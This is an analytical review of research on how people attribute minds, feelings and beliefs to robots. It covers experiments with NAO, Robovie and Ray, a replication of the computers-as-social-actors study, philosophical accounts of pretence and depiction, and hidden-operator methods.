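In general, the more human a robot looks, the more human qualities people attribute to it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* draws this conclusion from a large body of research. The size of the effect depends on which robots researchers compare and whom they ask. The paper also recommends distinguishing humanlikeness, which designers control, from anthropomorphism, which is an inference that observers may make from a robot's looks to a mind.

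Martini and colleagues tested how human a face has to look before people attribute a mind to it. They took pictures of a mechanical robot head, a more humanoid robot head and a human face, and used software to blend each into the next in steps of 10 per cent. Online, 160 people rated every picture on a seven-point scale for whether it looked alive, seemed to have a mind, would feel pain if it fell, would like to spend time with friends, and would make interesting conversation.

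Making the mechanical robot more humanoid had almost no effect on the ratings, which began to rise only when the face included human features. Two straight lines, one flat and one rising, fit the results better than a single curve. Martini and colleagues conclude that people must classify something as having a mind before extra human features make a difference. They cite earlier work by Looser and Wheatley, in which faces blended from puppet to person also began to seem alive only towards the human end.

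Another explanation is that the pictures on the rising line were partly photographs of a person. Raters who noticed a human face in them may have been judging the human, in which case we can learn little about robots from the results. The flat line is more useful to robot designers, but it is based on two robot heads that people saw only in still pictures. Two other robots could give a different result, as happened in an experiment with children.

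Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, showed Italian children aged five, seven and nine a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots. NAO has legs, hands with three moving fingers, and a face with what look like eyes and a mouth. Robovie has wheels and arms without hands. In a database of robots rated for human likeness, NAO scores about 45 out of 100 and robots like Robovie score around 30. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions about what each character could perceive, feel, want, imagine and know, five of each kind. Manzi and colleagues analysed the answers of 144 children.

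On average, the children said yes to 4.6 out of five questions about the person and 2.7 out of five about the robot. Those who saw NAO averaged 3.98 overall and those who saw Robovie averaged 3.4, but these figures appear to include their answers about the person. If both groups had the same average for the person, their averages for the robots differed by about twice as much, or a little over one question out of five.

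Five-year-olds attributed more to the robots than older children did, and it made little difference which robot they saw. They also attributed slightly less to the person than older children did, so they were not just saying yes to everything. The seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more to NAO than to Robovie. Experience seems to have made the older children more selective, but they judged by appearance, and a face and fingers are poor evidence that a robot can imagine things.

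Appearance also seems to matter less when children have other information. *The Minds That Matter* reports studies in which every robot had the same humanoid body, but researchers described the robots' mental abilities differently. Children rated a robot as more like themselves if told it had at least one kind of human-like mind (a capacity for thought, emotion or bodily feeling), and each kind raised the ratings by the same amount. The children judged similarity from what adults had told them, so the studies do not show that they would have worked out such differences by watching the robots.

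### Behaviour

Heider and Simmel's triangles looked nothing like people, so behaviour alone must be able to prompt mental descriptions. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018) argues that behaviour matters more than appearance. A very human-looking robot that moves badly tends to put people off, as in the "uncanny valley" that the roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970, where a nearly perfect likeness becomes disturbing. But people are inclined to treat an object that looks nothing like a person as a partner when it coordinates its movements with theirs. This comparison is about how much people like a robot and want to interact with it, which may differ from how much of a mind they attribute to it.

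People also tend to generalise from one behaviour to others they haven't seen. In *Selfhood-attribution in a social context*, participants rated small robots that resembled vehicles. One robot behaved in a way that suggested sensitivity to others, while a control robot did not. Participants rated the first robot higher for that sensitivity and also for learning, sharing attention and helping, but they rated the control robot higher for efficiency and a few other qualities. People could easily generalise in the same way about a social robot. If it turns its head towards a speaker, it has shown that it can locate a sound, but people may conclude that it is listening, will remember what they say and wants to help.

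Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, tried to separate how human a robot looks from how social it seems. Forty-two people played rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner against a person, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot with expressive eyes but no other human features, and a computer. The experimenters said that the computer chose at random and that the others were trying to win, but actually controlled the wins and losses themselves. Videos between games reminded participants who their opponent was, but the screen looked the same during every game, so any difference in brain activity during play had to come from what participants believed about the opponent.

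The experimenters examined brain regions that become more active when people think about other people's minds. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that activity would increase from the computer to the mechanical robot, then the humanoid, then the person. They found this trend in several regions, and concluded that people attribute more of a mind to a more human-like opponent.

But such a trend can appear even if people respond to both robots exactly as they do to the computer. A standard test for a trend across four conditions multiplies their averages by 3, 1, −1 and −3 and adds the results. Suppose that activity is 10 for the person and 4 for each of the other three. The sum is 30 + 4 − 4 − 12 = 18, which suggests an upward trend, although only the person's average differs from the rest. The actual results were similar. The person produced more activity than the other opponents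 in most of these regions, but neither robot differed reliably from the computer during the games. In one region on the right side of the brain, not even the person differed reliably from the computer.

Participants had rated the mechanical robot as more fun and more competitive than the humanoid, so Jastrzab and colleagues also tried ranking it second, behind the person, and the trend became stronger. They suggest that how social a robot seems may matter as much as how human it looks, or more. They call this analysis exploratory, and the caution is warranted because they chose the new order after seeing the ratings, and the two robots did not differ significantly from each other in the regions they had picked in advance. More activity in these regions is also at best indirect evidence that someone is attributing a mind, and average activity during the games was close to the resting baseline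 or slightly below it.

### What people hear about the robot

An observer's expectations can matter as much as what the robot does. Martini and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to follow a robot's gaze if they believed a human, not a program, controlled its eye movements, even though the movements were the same.

Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, compared the effect of such expectations, known as framing, with the effect of behaviour. They first showed one online group a picture of NAO with one of two descriptions. Both gave the same facts, but one made the robot sound as if it had more of a mind. They then showed another online group videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between poles. In the social version, NAO said "we", looked back and forth between the player and the game,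 waved, nodded, scratched its head as if thinking, and varied its phrases. In the non-social version, it watched only the game and used one fixed phrase for each event.

In the third experiment, 99 people at Uppsala University read one of the descriptions and then worked on the puzzle with a real NAO that behaved in one of the two ways. The robot ran on its own but had to ask participants to move the discs. In all three experiments, people rated the robot's mental abilities on a five-point scale.

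| What varied | Participants | Lower condition | Higher condition | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, online | 77 | 2.14 | 2.79 | 0.76 |
| Behaviour, on video | 62 | 1.79 | 2.39 | 0.82 |
| Description, physical robot | 99 | 2.31 | 2.50 | about 0.24 |
| Behaviour, physical robot | 99 | 2.31 | 2.50 | about 0.24 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The effects were fairly large online. The researchers had expected to find both differences again with the physical robot, but neither was statistically significant.

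Wallkötter and colleagues did not find that a robot's description or behaviour had an effect when people met the physical robot, but they did not show that the effects were absent. With about 50 people in each group, the results fit anything from no effect to one of about 0.6. They suggest that a paragraph of description or a few gestures may count for less when people play with a robot for several minutes, because people then notice many other things about it. But when they tested directly whether the effects were smaller with the physical robot than online, the result was not significant for either the description (p = 0.069) or the behaviour (p = 0.107).

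The experiments also differed in their timing and participants. The online participants filled in the questionnaire right after seeing the description or the video, while those in Uppsala played a whole game between reading the description and rating the robot. The first two samples came from an online labour market and the third was recruited at a university. In the video study, 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed an attention check, so the effect of 0.82 comes from an unusually attentive minority. A fair comparison would randomly assign people from one population to either a video or a real robot, and Wallkötter and colleagues recommend a larger study of this kind.

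People who met the robot rated its mind higher than those who watched the videos, which is weak evidence that physical presence raises attributions overall. If it does, being in the room with a robot could make people more willing to see a mind in it, while the details of its introduction matter less. The same differences between the samples could also explain the higher ratings.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient (able to sense and feel) raised ratings of its mind more than describing it as autonomous did. It also made people more inclined to give AI moral consideration, while autonomy made AI seem more threatening.

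As expected, people who had just read that an AI can feel said that it had more of a mind. They also made assumptions about traits the text had not mentioned. Those who read that the AI was sentient rated it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of reading about autonomy on ratings of sentience. Even if agency and experience are separate dimensions, information about one affects what people assume about the other. Participants only read about the AI, so Wallkötter's results with NAO are a reason to be careful about applying these findings to a robot that people can see and talk to.

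### What was consistent by 2022

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies from psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Across these studies, people attributed mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. How socially a robot behaved seemed to affect its place in this order. People's tendency to attribute mental states to robots also depended on their own age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity.

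This supports the general outline of the three-factor theory better than any single experiment does. But the review also found that results conflicted depending on how researchers measured attributions. People's questionnaire answers do not always match their behavior or brain activity. A person might deny in writing that a robot sees anything and still follow its gaze, which may or may not express a belief that it sees. Because differences in questionnaire scores and in brain activity may reflect different things, there is no single figure for how much a human face or a social gesture adds to attributions of mind.

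### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued in the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers automatically. This claim, known as Computers Are Social Actors, is the best-known explanation of why people respond socially to machines, and it doesn't require people to attribute minds to them. Early experiments by Nass and others seemed to support it. *Talking body* mentions that people thought better of a computer if the experimenter labelled it a teammate, and that they preferred computers that flattered them.

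Reeves and Nass based their explanation on evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that praised you or took turns in a conversation was a person. The human brain therefore developed quick, automatic reactions to such signals, and computers have not been around nearly long enough to change them. Reeves and Nass distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics. They also claimed that everyone has these reactions, whatever their age or experience, a claim specific enough for later researchers to test.

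People tend to judge an interviewer's performance more kindly if the interviewer asks them directly than if someone else does. The central experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people show computers the same politeness. Each participant studied facts about American culture on a computer, took a test on them, and then read the computer's praise for its own teaching. One group then rated the computer on the same machine, another on an identical machine in another room, and a third on paper. The program called itself "this computer" and never "I", had no face or voice, and did not mention emotions, so that participants would not be encouraged to think of it as a person.

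The original study had only 10 participants in each group. Those who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who answered on the other one. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper group. Both groups averaged 5.7, and the effect size was −0.03. The original study had also found that answers on the same computer varied less, as one would expect if people were telling white lies, but Heyselaar did not find this.

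Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to new technology. She argues that in the early 1990s a computer that praised itself was a novelty even for people who used computers every day, but by 2022 it no longer was. She cites studies in which children's extra learning from a robot tutor diminished after three weeks, and in which people felt less close to a chatbot friend each time they talked to it.

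Her experiment is strong evidence against the claim that everyone reacts this way to every computer, but much weaker evidence for her explanation, which she did not test. She sorts earlier studies by whether the technology was new at the time, but the sorting seems flexible. A robot that asked for help in 2016 counts as new, while a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 count as familiar. Without an independent measure of novelty, it is too easy to call a machine familiar after an experiment fails to find the effect. The original result may also have been a fluke, since chance can easily produce a large difference between groups of 10 people.

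Heyselaar herself raises another possibility. People now expect computers to share data, so her participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the first would receive what they typed on the second. Both average ratings were near the higher figure from 1994, which fits this explanation rather well. If people had stopped being polite, one might expect both to be near the lower figure. But it is risky to compare ratings from different students in different countries nearly 30 years apart, and asking participants what they thought the computers shared would be a better test.

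*One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a task that measures whether people are considerate enough to leave someone else a choice. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards other humans, even after the researchers had adjusted the situation to suit robots. The paper also cites findings that people cooperate more with humans than with robots. These results fit the order Thellman and colleagues reported, in which robots come between computers and people. They are a problem only for a strong version of the social-actors claim, that people treat machines just as they treat each other.

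### Robots that use language models

Most of the robots in these experiments followed scripts. NAO's social behaviour in Uppsala consisted of six gestures and a small set of phrases. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots that use large language models, describes robots that can produce unscripted social signals, make up stories with people and start conversations. One system makes small talk with users while they warm up.

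The three-factor theory predicts that people will attribute minds to such robots more than to scripted ones. Fluent conversation brings human knowledge to mind, varied replies are harder to predict, and a robot that asks about someone's day offers company. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* lists cues that make conversational AI feel social, including a human name, a voice and the word "I". The 1994 experimenters deliberately left these cues out, so a failure to repeat their experiment on a desktop computer is weak evidence about a robot that has all of them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result but assumes, rather than shows, that people will respond socially to language models, because these are still new and their social cues are richer. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the response should also fade as people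 get used to talking robots.

Researchers have begun to separate the effects of a language model from those of the robot's body. *AI or Human?* (2025) used the same robot with words from either a language model or a human operator. Both could consult the same document about a fictional university building, and the robot answered people's questions or accepted a package from them. In some sessions it approached people and followed their heads with its gaze, and in others it stayed in place and moved only its arm. This design can show whether people react differently to a person's words and a program's when the body is the same. However, each conversation was a single turn, so people had little chance to notice what usually distinguishes the two, such as whether the speaker keeps track of what they said earlier.

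*How to express social presence* (2026) examines whether sight and memory make a robot that can already talk freely seem more human. The researchers gave robots unrestricted conversation, sight of the person and the surroundings, and memories of earlier meetings. The comparison is useful because people who generalise from one ability to another, as they did with the vehicle-like robots, might assume that a fluent robot can also see and remember, even if it can't.

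For robots like these, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. A robot that stores a record of earlier meetings and uses it in conversation does remember people in the functional sense. An experiment could give the same robot a working memory in half of its conversations and only a stock greeting, such as "good to see you again", in the other half. If people credited it with remembering them equally often in both, that would show they were responding to the greeting rather than to the memory.

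## Whether people who treat a robot as minded believe that it is

Someone who says that a robot with a stock greeting remembers her over-attributes memory to it only if she believes what she says. Most experiments don't measure belief directly. They record what people do to a robot, or which number they choose on a scale. The difference between these measures and belief matters most for feelings, since there is no good reason to think that a scripted robot is ever afraid.

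### A robot that asks to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a NAO robot. The researchers said they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script. Each participant planned a week's activities with the robot and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. For some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and for the others it only recorded their answers. A voice over the loudspeaker then said that saving the data would take a while, and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the participants, the robot cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!"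 and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on. Only one of the other 42 did. Those who switched it off waited an average of ten seconds if the robot had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. The 14 who left it on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot and six did not want to act against its will, but three said they left it on simply because they had the choice, two wanted to see whether it would go on interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

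Horstmann and colleagues think that the objection made the robot seem autonomous, and therefore more alive. They had participants rate how alive it seemed but did not analyse those ratings, and they do not report asking whether it could be afraid. The waiting times also fit their explanation poorly. They had expected people to hesitate longest over a robot that had been sociable, but after an objection, people waited 6.2 seconds if they had met the sociable robot and 14.4 seconds if they had met the businesslike one. If hesitation reflected a belief that the robot had feelings, people should have hesitated longer over the sociable robot, since it had been talking about its likes and dislikes. Surprise explains the result better, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with the impression the businesslike robot had made.

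Surprise doesn't explain the 13 people who left the robot on. Some of them may have thought it was frightened, but they didn't have to give anything up to be kind. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others in which kindness meant defying the experimenter. It was modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter urged people to give a student stronger and stronger electric shocks, but it used a robot as the student. The participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In the corresponding experiment with a human student, who was only acting, 40 per cent did. If the participants had believed that the robot was suffering as a person would, some of them should have refused. They may still have believed that it felt something milder, or that its pain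 mattered less.

### Robovie and the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) came closer to measuring belief because it included interviews. Ninety children and teenagers each met Robovie, a wheeled robot which a hidden operator controlled throughout. Over 15 minutes Robovie shook hands, talked about an aquarium, asked for a hug, which 94 per cent gave, and started a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this was unfair because it had not had enough guesses. When the experimenter answered that it was just a robot, Robovie said the remark hurt its feelings, and at the closet door it said it was scared of being alone in the dark. The first experimenter then interviewed each participant for 50 minutes.

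| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% |

Overall, 54 per cent of the children said that it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Ninety-eight per cent said this about a person, and nobody said it about a broom. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. A child had to object, say that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a reason based on fairness or welfare. Thirty-one per cent met all three conditions for Robovie and 74 per cent for a person. Few of the children ruled out selling Robovie, but this doesn't show that they doubted its feelings, because people buy and sell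 dogs.

Near the end, the interviewer mentioned that another child thought someone at a computer was controlling the robot, and 81 per cent of the children disagreed. They were mistaken, and this is the clearest false belief in the study. It also affects how we should interpret their other answers, because a child who thinks Robovie came up with its own objections has a fair reason to think that something in Robovie objects.

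### Feeling without believing

In 2024, the philosopher Simon Coghlan argued that it may be a popular myth that people commonly believe machines have feelings. Most people deny believing this when asked, so some who think the belief is common say it is subconscious. Coghlan does not claim to have refuted those who think it is common, but he argues that they need a better case, because the behaviour they cite also occurs where nobody suspects a false belief.

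Coghlan's main example comes from the film *Sleepless in Seattle*. A woman bursts into tears while describing what happens to the heroine of another film, who is left disabled by a car accident. When the men around her tease her, she begins to laugh at herself. She is no longer absorbed in the story, but she hasn't changed her mind. She never believed that a real woman had suffered, and it would not have occurred to her to send a sympathy card. Coghlan thinks that someone who pities a struggling robot may likewise be absorbed in what it appears to feel without ever believing that it feels anything.

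He makes a similar point about language. Anyone watching a puppet sob would call it sad, and we would worry about a person who couldn't see that it was. Calling a wailing robot sad is just as natural and need not imply that the robot has an inner life.

Coghlan also uses Heider and Simmel's film to argue against the usual explanation of anthropomorphism, which is that people project human feelings onto anything slightly human, by the same process whether it is a robot or a triangle. It is hard to accept that the students believed a cardboard triangle was angry, and if the process doesn't produce belief in that case, it need not do so with robots. His opponents can reply that it produces belief only when the likeness is strong enough. That may be true, but then they need evidence from robots rather than from triangles.

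Some of them say instead that people project feelings onto robots just as they do onto dogs. Coghlan doubts that people normally project feelings onto dogs. He cites the philosopher Rob Sparrow's observation that dogs provide some of our best examples of loyalty, so our idea of loyalty was never based on humans alone. Coghlan suggests that the same is true of fear and pain. He accepts that his view is controversial, and it is nearly the opposite of Wynne's view that mental words can't be separated from their human meaning.

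One objection is that a robot, unlike a character in a film, can be hugged, insulted and talked to for months. Coghlan answers that puppets also have bodies and respond to their audiences, and nobody thinks this makes people believe puppets have feelings. But an audience knows that a puppet's words come from a puppeteer, whereas most of the children in the closet study thought Robovie's words came from Robovie.

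Coghlan also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his view. He points out that behaviour, brain activity and even a statement of belief can each be interpreted without assuming that the person really believes the robot has feelings. He is right about each kind of evidence on its own, but some combination of them ought to be enough to show belief. For example, a belief should last after the person is no longer absorbed in the interaction, so a participant who thought that NAO had really been terrified should still want to know, after the session, what was going to happen to it.

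### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, offer a fuller account of how people can talk to a robot they know is a machine. They propose that people see the raw machinery, interpret it as depicting a character, and then pretend to interact with that character. Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* compares robots to puppets, stage actors and ventriloquists' dummies. According to the theory, people also recognise that someone, such as the robot's designer or owner, is responsible for the depiction. This could explain how a child can hug Robovie and still say that a person can sell it, since the child would be hugging the character, who loves coral and fears the dark, but talking about selling the machine.

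In Coghlan's account, people pretend less. He agrees that a child who comforts an expressionless doll has to imagine that it is upset, but a robot that cries and writhes looks upset without any effort from the viewer.

In one of the 29 commentaries on Clark and Fischer's article, Malle and Zhao (2023) object that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. If only the first claim were true, people would be mistaking a depiction for the real thing, which would be over-attribution. The theory can therefore rule out false belief only if the second claim is true, which has to be shown by experiment.

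Some commentators thought that the evidence was against the view that people treat a robot as a machine depicting a character, because people immersed in an interaction treat the robot as a real social agent. This is not decisive, since people immersed in a pretence would do the same. A better objection is that people may put robots in a category of their own. When Kahn and colleagues asked children whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no. The other 38 per cent would not choose, and one said, "he's half living, half not." A child who thought of Robovie as a machine depicting a character should have had no trouble saying it was not alive.

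Clark had already argued in 2008 that people only pretend that robots are social beings, and Kahn and colleagues replied to him. They said that the children had kept to their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them to explain, and that their behaviour matched their answers. This is weak evidence against pretence, because children can keep up a game for an hour. Rachel Severson's dissertation provides stronger evidence. She asked seven- and ten-year-olds about a robot dinosaur called Pleo and other things, including a stuffed dog. If a child said, for instance, that Pleo could feel being touched, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. Their answers showed pretence about the stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

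Rueben (2023) warns in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that people may not be able to report accurately whether they are treating a robot as a depiction. Severson's result partly answers this concern, because the children could recognise pretence with the stuffed dog. But the result counts more against Clark and Fischer than against Coghlan, who doesn't think people have to pretend. What the result shows also depends on what the children meant by "feel", since a robot with touch sensors does detect a touch.

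### What adults say when asked directly

The 15-year-olds in the closet study attributed less to Robovie than the younger children did. Kahn and colleagues did not test adults, but Heather Gary, also at the University of Washington, did. In her first study, adults worked with Robovie on a creative task and said it deserved credit. Some mentioned fairness unprompted, but Gary could not tell whether they thought the robot could experience unfairness or only that leaving it out would be unfair.

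Gary (2014) designed a further study to separate the two, reported in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness to a Humanoid Social Robot*. She showed 48 adults a seven-minute video in which the robot Robovie helped a man design a Zen rock garden. Half of them read that the robot acted by itself, and half read that an experimenter in a hidden room was controlling it. Gary then asked whether it would be unfair to Robovie to leave its name off an award for the design and, separately, whether Robovie could experience unfairness if that happened.

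The adults were willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation, and significantly more willing if they had read that it acted by itself. But they said that it could not experience unfairness. They seem to have meant "unfair to Robovie" as something closer to "Robovie earned the credit" than to a claim about its feelings. The study was small, and its participants watched a robot that never complained, so people who had just heard a robot beg might have answered differently.

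Some of the children in the closet study must have made the same distinction. Eighty-eight per cent agreed with Robovie that it was unfair to stop its turn, but only 60 per cent clearly said that it had feelings. So at least 28 per cent accepted the complaint without clearly saying that the robot had feelings.

Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish mind perception from mind ascription. Mind perception is a person's sense of what a robot can perceive, feel or work out, which begins to form as soon as they meet it. Mind ascription is an explicit decision that the robot has a mind. The paper combines six studies in which 967 people in total watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Ray had each of 20 abilities, and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind.

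In five of the studies, between 38 and 56 per cent of participants said yes, or 51 per cent overall. The paper's summary table gives 70 per cent for the sixth study, but its statistical analysis implies 30 per cent, so the yes and no answers are probably swapped in the table. In all six studies, the average rating for feelings was below the midpoint of 4. In one study, 47 per cent said that Ray had a mind, although the average rating for feelings was only 2.55. Most of those who said yes were probably thinking of something other than feelings, such as the ability to perceive and remember, which participants rated much higher.

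Among people who gave Ray's other abilities the same ratings, each extra point for feelings still multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.76, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of a yes to about 64 per cent. Koban and Banks do not know which judgement came first. Some people may have decided that Ray had a mind and then rated its feelings to match. Participants gave both answers after meeting or watching the robot, so neither measures their immediate reactions. Koban and Banks recommend combining indirect measures during the encounter with questions afterwards.

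Two of the six studies used representative samples of US adults, so they come closest of the six to a survey of belief. In one, 38 per cent of 176 people said that the robot, Ray, had a mind, and in the other, 56 per cent of 410 did. Both groups answered the same question about the same robot, but the first saw Ray behave morally or immorally, while the second saw it behave in morally ambiguous ways. Neither figure is a general measure of belief in robot minds, and attributing a mind to Ray is not the same as attributing felt experience to it. The figures are even less informative about chatbots, because Ray spoke only prepared lines.

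### How a questionnaire can create an attribution

Thirty-eight per cent of the children would not call Robovie living or non-living, which a yes-or-no question would have hidden. If the interviewer had made them choose, anywhere from 14 to 52 per cent of the whole group could have called Robovie alive, with no difference in the children's opinions. Koban and Banks's question about whether Ray had a mind offered no middle answer, so some of those who said yes may only have found yes less wrong than no. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem when they counted answers about feelings, because they grouped undecided and in-between answers with the noes.

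The wording of questions can mislead too. Earlier researchers asked children whether it was all right to throw AIBO, a robot dog, in the garbage or to destroy it. On questions like these, 76 per cent of the children gave answers that seemed to grant AIBO moral standing, compared with 86 per cent for a living dog. But a child might also object to throwing away an expensive computer because it would be a waste. In a study of AIBO owners' online discussions, only 12 per cent of the messages suggested that the robot had moral standing. Nobody was asking the owners about this, so they may have thought about it more often than they wrote about it, and the true figure could be well above 12 per cent but well below 76.

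"Can Robovie be sad?" has a similar problem. A child who says yes could mean that Robovie acts sad, that it has a state that functions like sadness, or that it feels sad. Robovie had also just told the children that it was hurt and scared, so a child who said yes might only have been repeating what it said. An interviewer could ask whether Robovie feels sad as a dog does or only acts sad, and accept "something in between" and "I don't know" as answers. The interviewer could also ask the same questions about a puppet and a film character. If people said that the puppet felt sad as often as they said the robot did, their answers about the robot would not be evidence of a special belief about robots.

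Rating scales can also make uncertainty look like belief. If one group gives a robot an average of 2 out of 7 for feelings and another gives it 3, researchers may report that the second group attributed more feeling to it. But both averages are on the disagree side of the scale, and the second group may only have been less sure that the robot felt nothing.

### Who holds a false belief

False beliefs about how a robot works are easy to demonstrate. Most of the children in the closet study thought Robovie was acting by itself when it was not. People can also be wrong about what they are talking to, as when restaurant staff took a phone booking from Google's Duplex system and thought the caller was human. They may well have believed the caller had feelings, but only because they did not know it was a machine.

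The best evidence that people can know they are facing a robot and still falsely believe it has feelings comes from children aged about seven to 12. Around two-thirds of the nine- and 12-year-olds clearly said that Robovie had feelings, and Severson's younger participants did not seem to be pretending about Pleo. Some of these children may have meant something weaker than felt experience, but it would be surprising if all of them did. Fewer than half of the 15-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings.

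Most adults who responded socially to scripted robots have not been shown to hold a false belief. They pitied NAO, wanted Robovie to get credit and often said that Ray had a mind. But when researchers asked separately about experience, Gary's participants denied it and Koban and Banks's leaned towards denying it. These are group results, so they don't rule out that some individuals believed the robot could feel, and some probably did. The participants who left NAO on because they felt sorry for it could plausibly be among them, but researchers would have to ask them.

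Coghlan allows that conversation with a language model might produce real belief, because a fluent chatbot has no stiff joints or whirring motors to remind people that it is a machine. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, knew that LaMDA was the company's chatbot but came to believe that it could feel. He argued in public that it was sentient, and went on defending the claim outside the conversations that had prompted it. This is much better evidence of belief than a few seconds' hesitation over an off switch, though one case doesn't establish how common such a belief is.

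## Testing rival explanations of robot behaviour

Lemoine took LaMDA's sentences about feelings as evidence of feelings. He was choosing between explanations, as Morgan did with Tony, but the rival explanations are different for a machine. For an animal, the usual lower explanation is associative learning. A robot's behaviour may come from a hidden person at the controls, a script, or a simple rule linking its sensors to its motors. It may also come from training on human data, which produces imitation, or from a general internal model that the robot uses in many situations. It makes sense to check these explanations in this order, because the earlier ones are usually easier to check and, if true, leave less for a mind in the robot to explain.

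### What carries over from animals

The evolutionary arguments on both sides fail for robots. De Waal relied on the ancestors that chimpanzees share with people, and robots have no such ancestors. Morgan relied partly on the assumption that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower ones, but a program can prove theorems without being able to learn that a bell means food. Engineers sometimes add features because buyers like them, so the arguments can't be rescued by claiming that engineers, like natural selection, build only what a task requires. It is also easier to find out which features engineers included than to infer them from the reasons they had.

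Carruthers's argument for giving lower processes better starting odds still holds for robots in a narrower form. Researchers and companies have often used scripts and hidden operators, so both explanations deserve high starting odds when a maker shows a robot doing something impressive without explaining how it was done.

Observers' bias is also a problem with robots, and probably a more serious one than with animals, because designers often choose a robot's eyes, voice and name to make people see a mind behind them. A robot's resemblance to a person is therefore weak evidence that it has a mind. If it hangs its head when someone scolds it, the likelihood ratio between "it is ashamed" and "someone built it to look ashamed" is close to 1. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch says it is reasonable to infer feeling from behaviour in animals that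 evolved as we did and have similar nervous systems. He sees a "huge problem" in doing the same with AI, partly because nobody knows whether experience requires a biological brain.

Somebody can usually open a robot, whereas Morgan's chronometer could not open the other timepieces it studied. An engineer can read the robot's code and logs, switch off one part, and see what changes. But looking inside a system does not guarantee understanding it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that facts about a language model's architecture, size, training data and learning objective are often not enough to settle what it can do. Researchers also need experiments on its behaviour and its inner workings. A visitor to a care home can't inspect a robot's workings at all unless the manufacturer lets her.

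### A hidden operator

In 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing automaton, known as the Turk, with a human player concealed in its cabinet. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that there had to be a person inside, partly because the Turk did not move at regular intervals, as he thought a machine would. He was right about the person, but his argument was bad, since a modern chess program also takes longer over some moves than others. A test that detects a human operator by what machines supposedly can't do soon goes out of date, because later machines may be able to do it.

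In Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. Researchers use this method to study how people would respond to abilities that robots do not yet have. Kahn's Robovie, Horstmann's NAO and Koban and Banks's Ray all worked this way. Such studies can produce good evidence about the participants, but any wit or fear the robot appears to show is evidence only of what the operator or the script supplied.

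The operator may also have information that the robot could not get. Laurel Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments in 2012 and found that about 91 per cent limited what the operator could make the robot do, while only 11 per cent limited what the operator could recognise. If an operator hears a participant mumble and picks the right reply, the robot seems to understand speech that its microphones and software might have missed. An experimenter who wants to know how people would treat a real robot should give the operator only the information that the robot's sensors provide.

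Hidden operators used to be mainly a problem for readers of experiments and visitors to trade fairs, but they are now coming into homes. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot that costs $20,000. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters and did not see it complete any task by itself. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which a person in a virtual reality headset controlled every movement as the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, took two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

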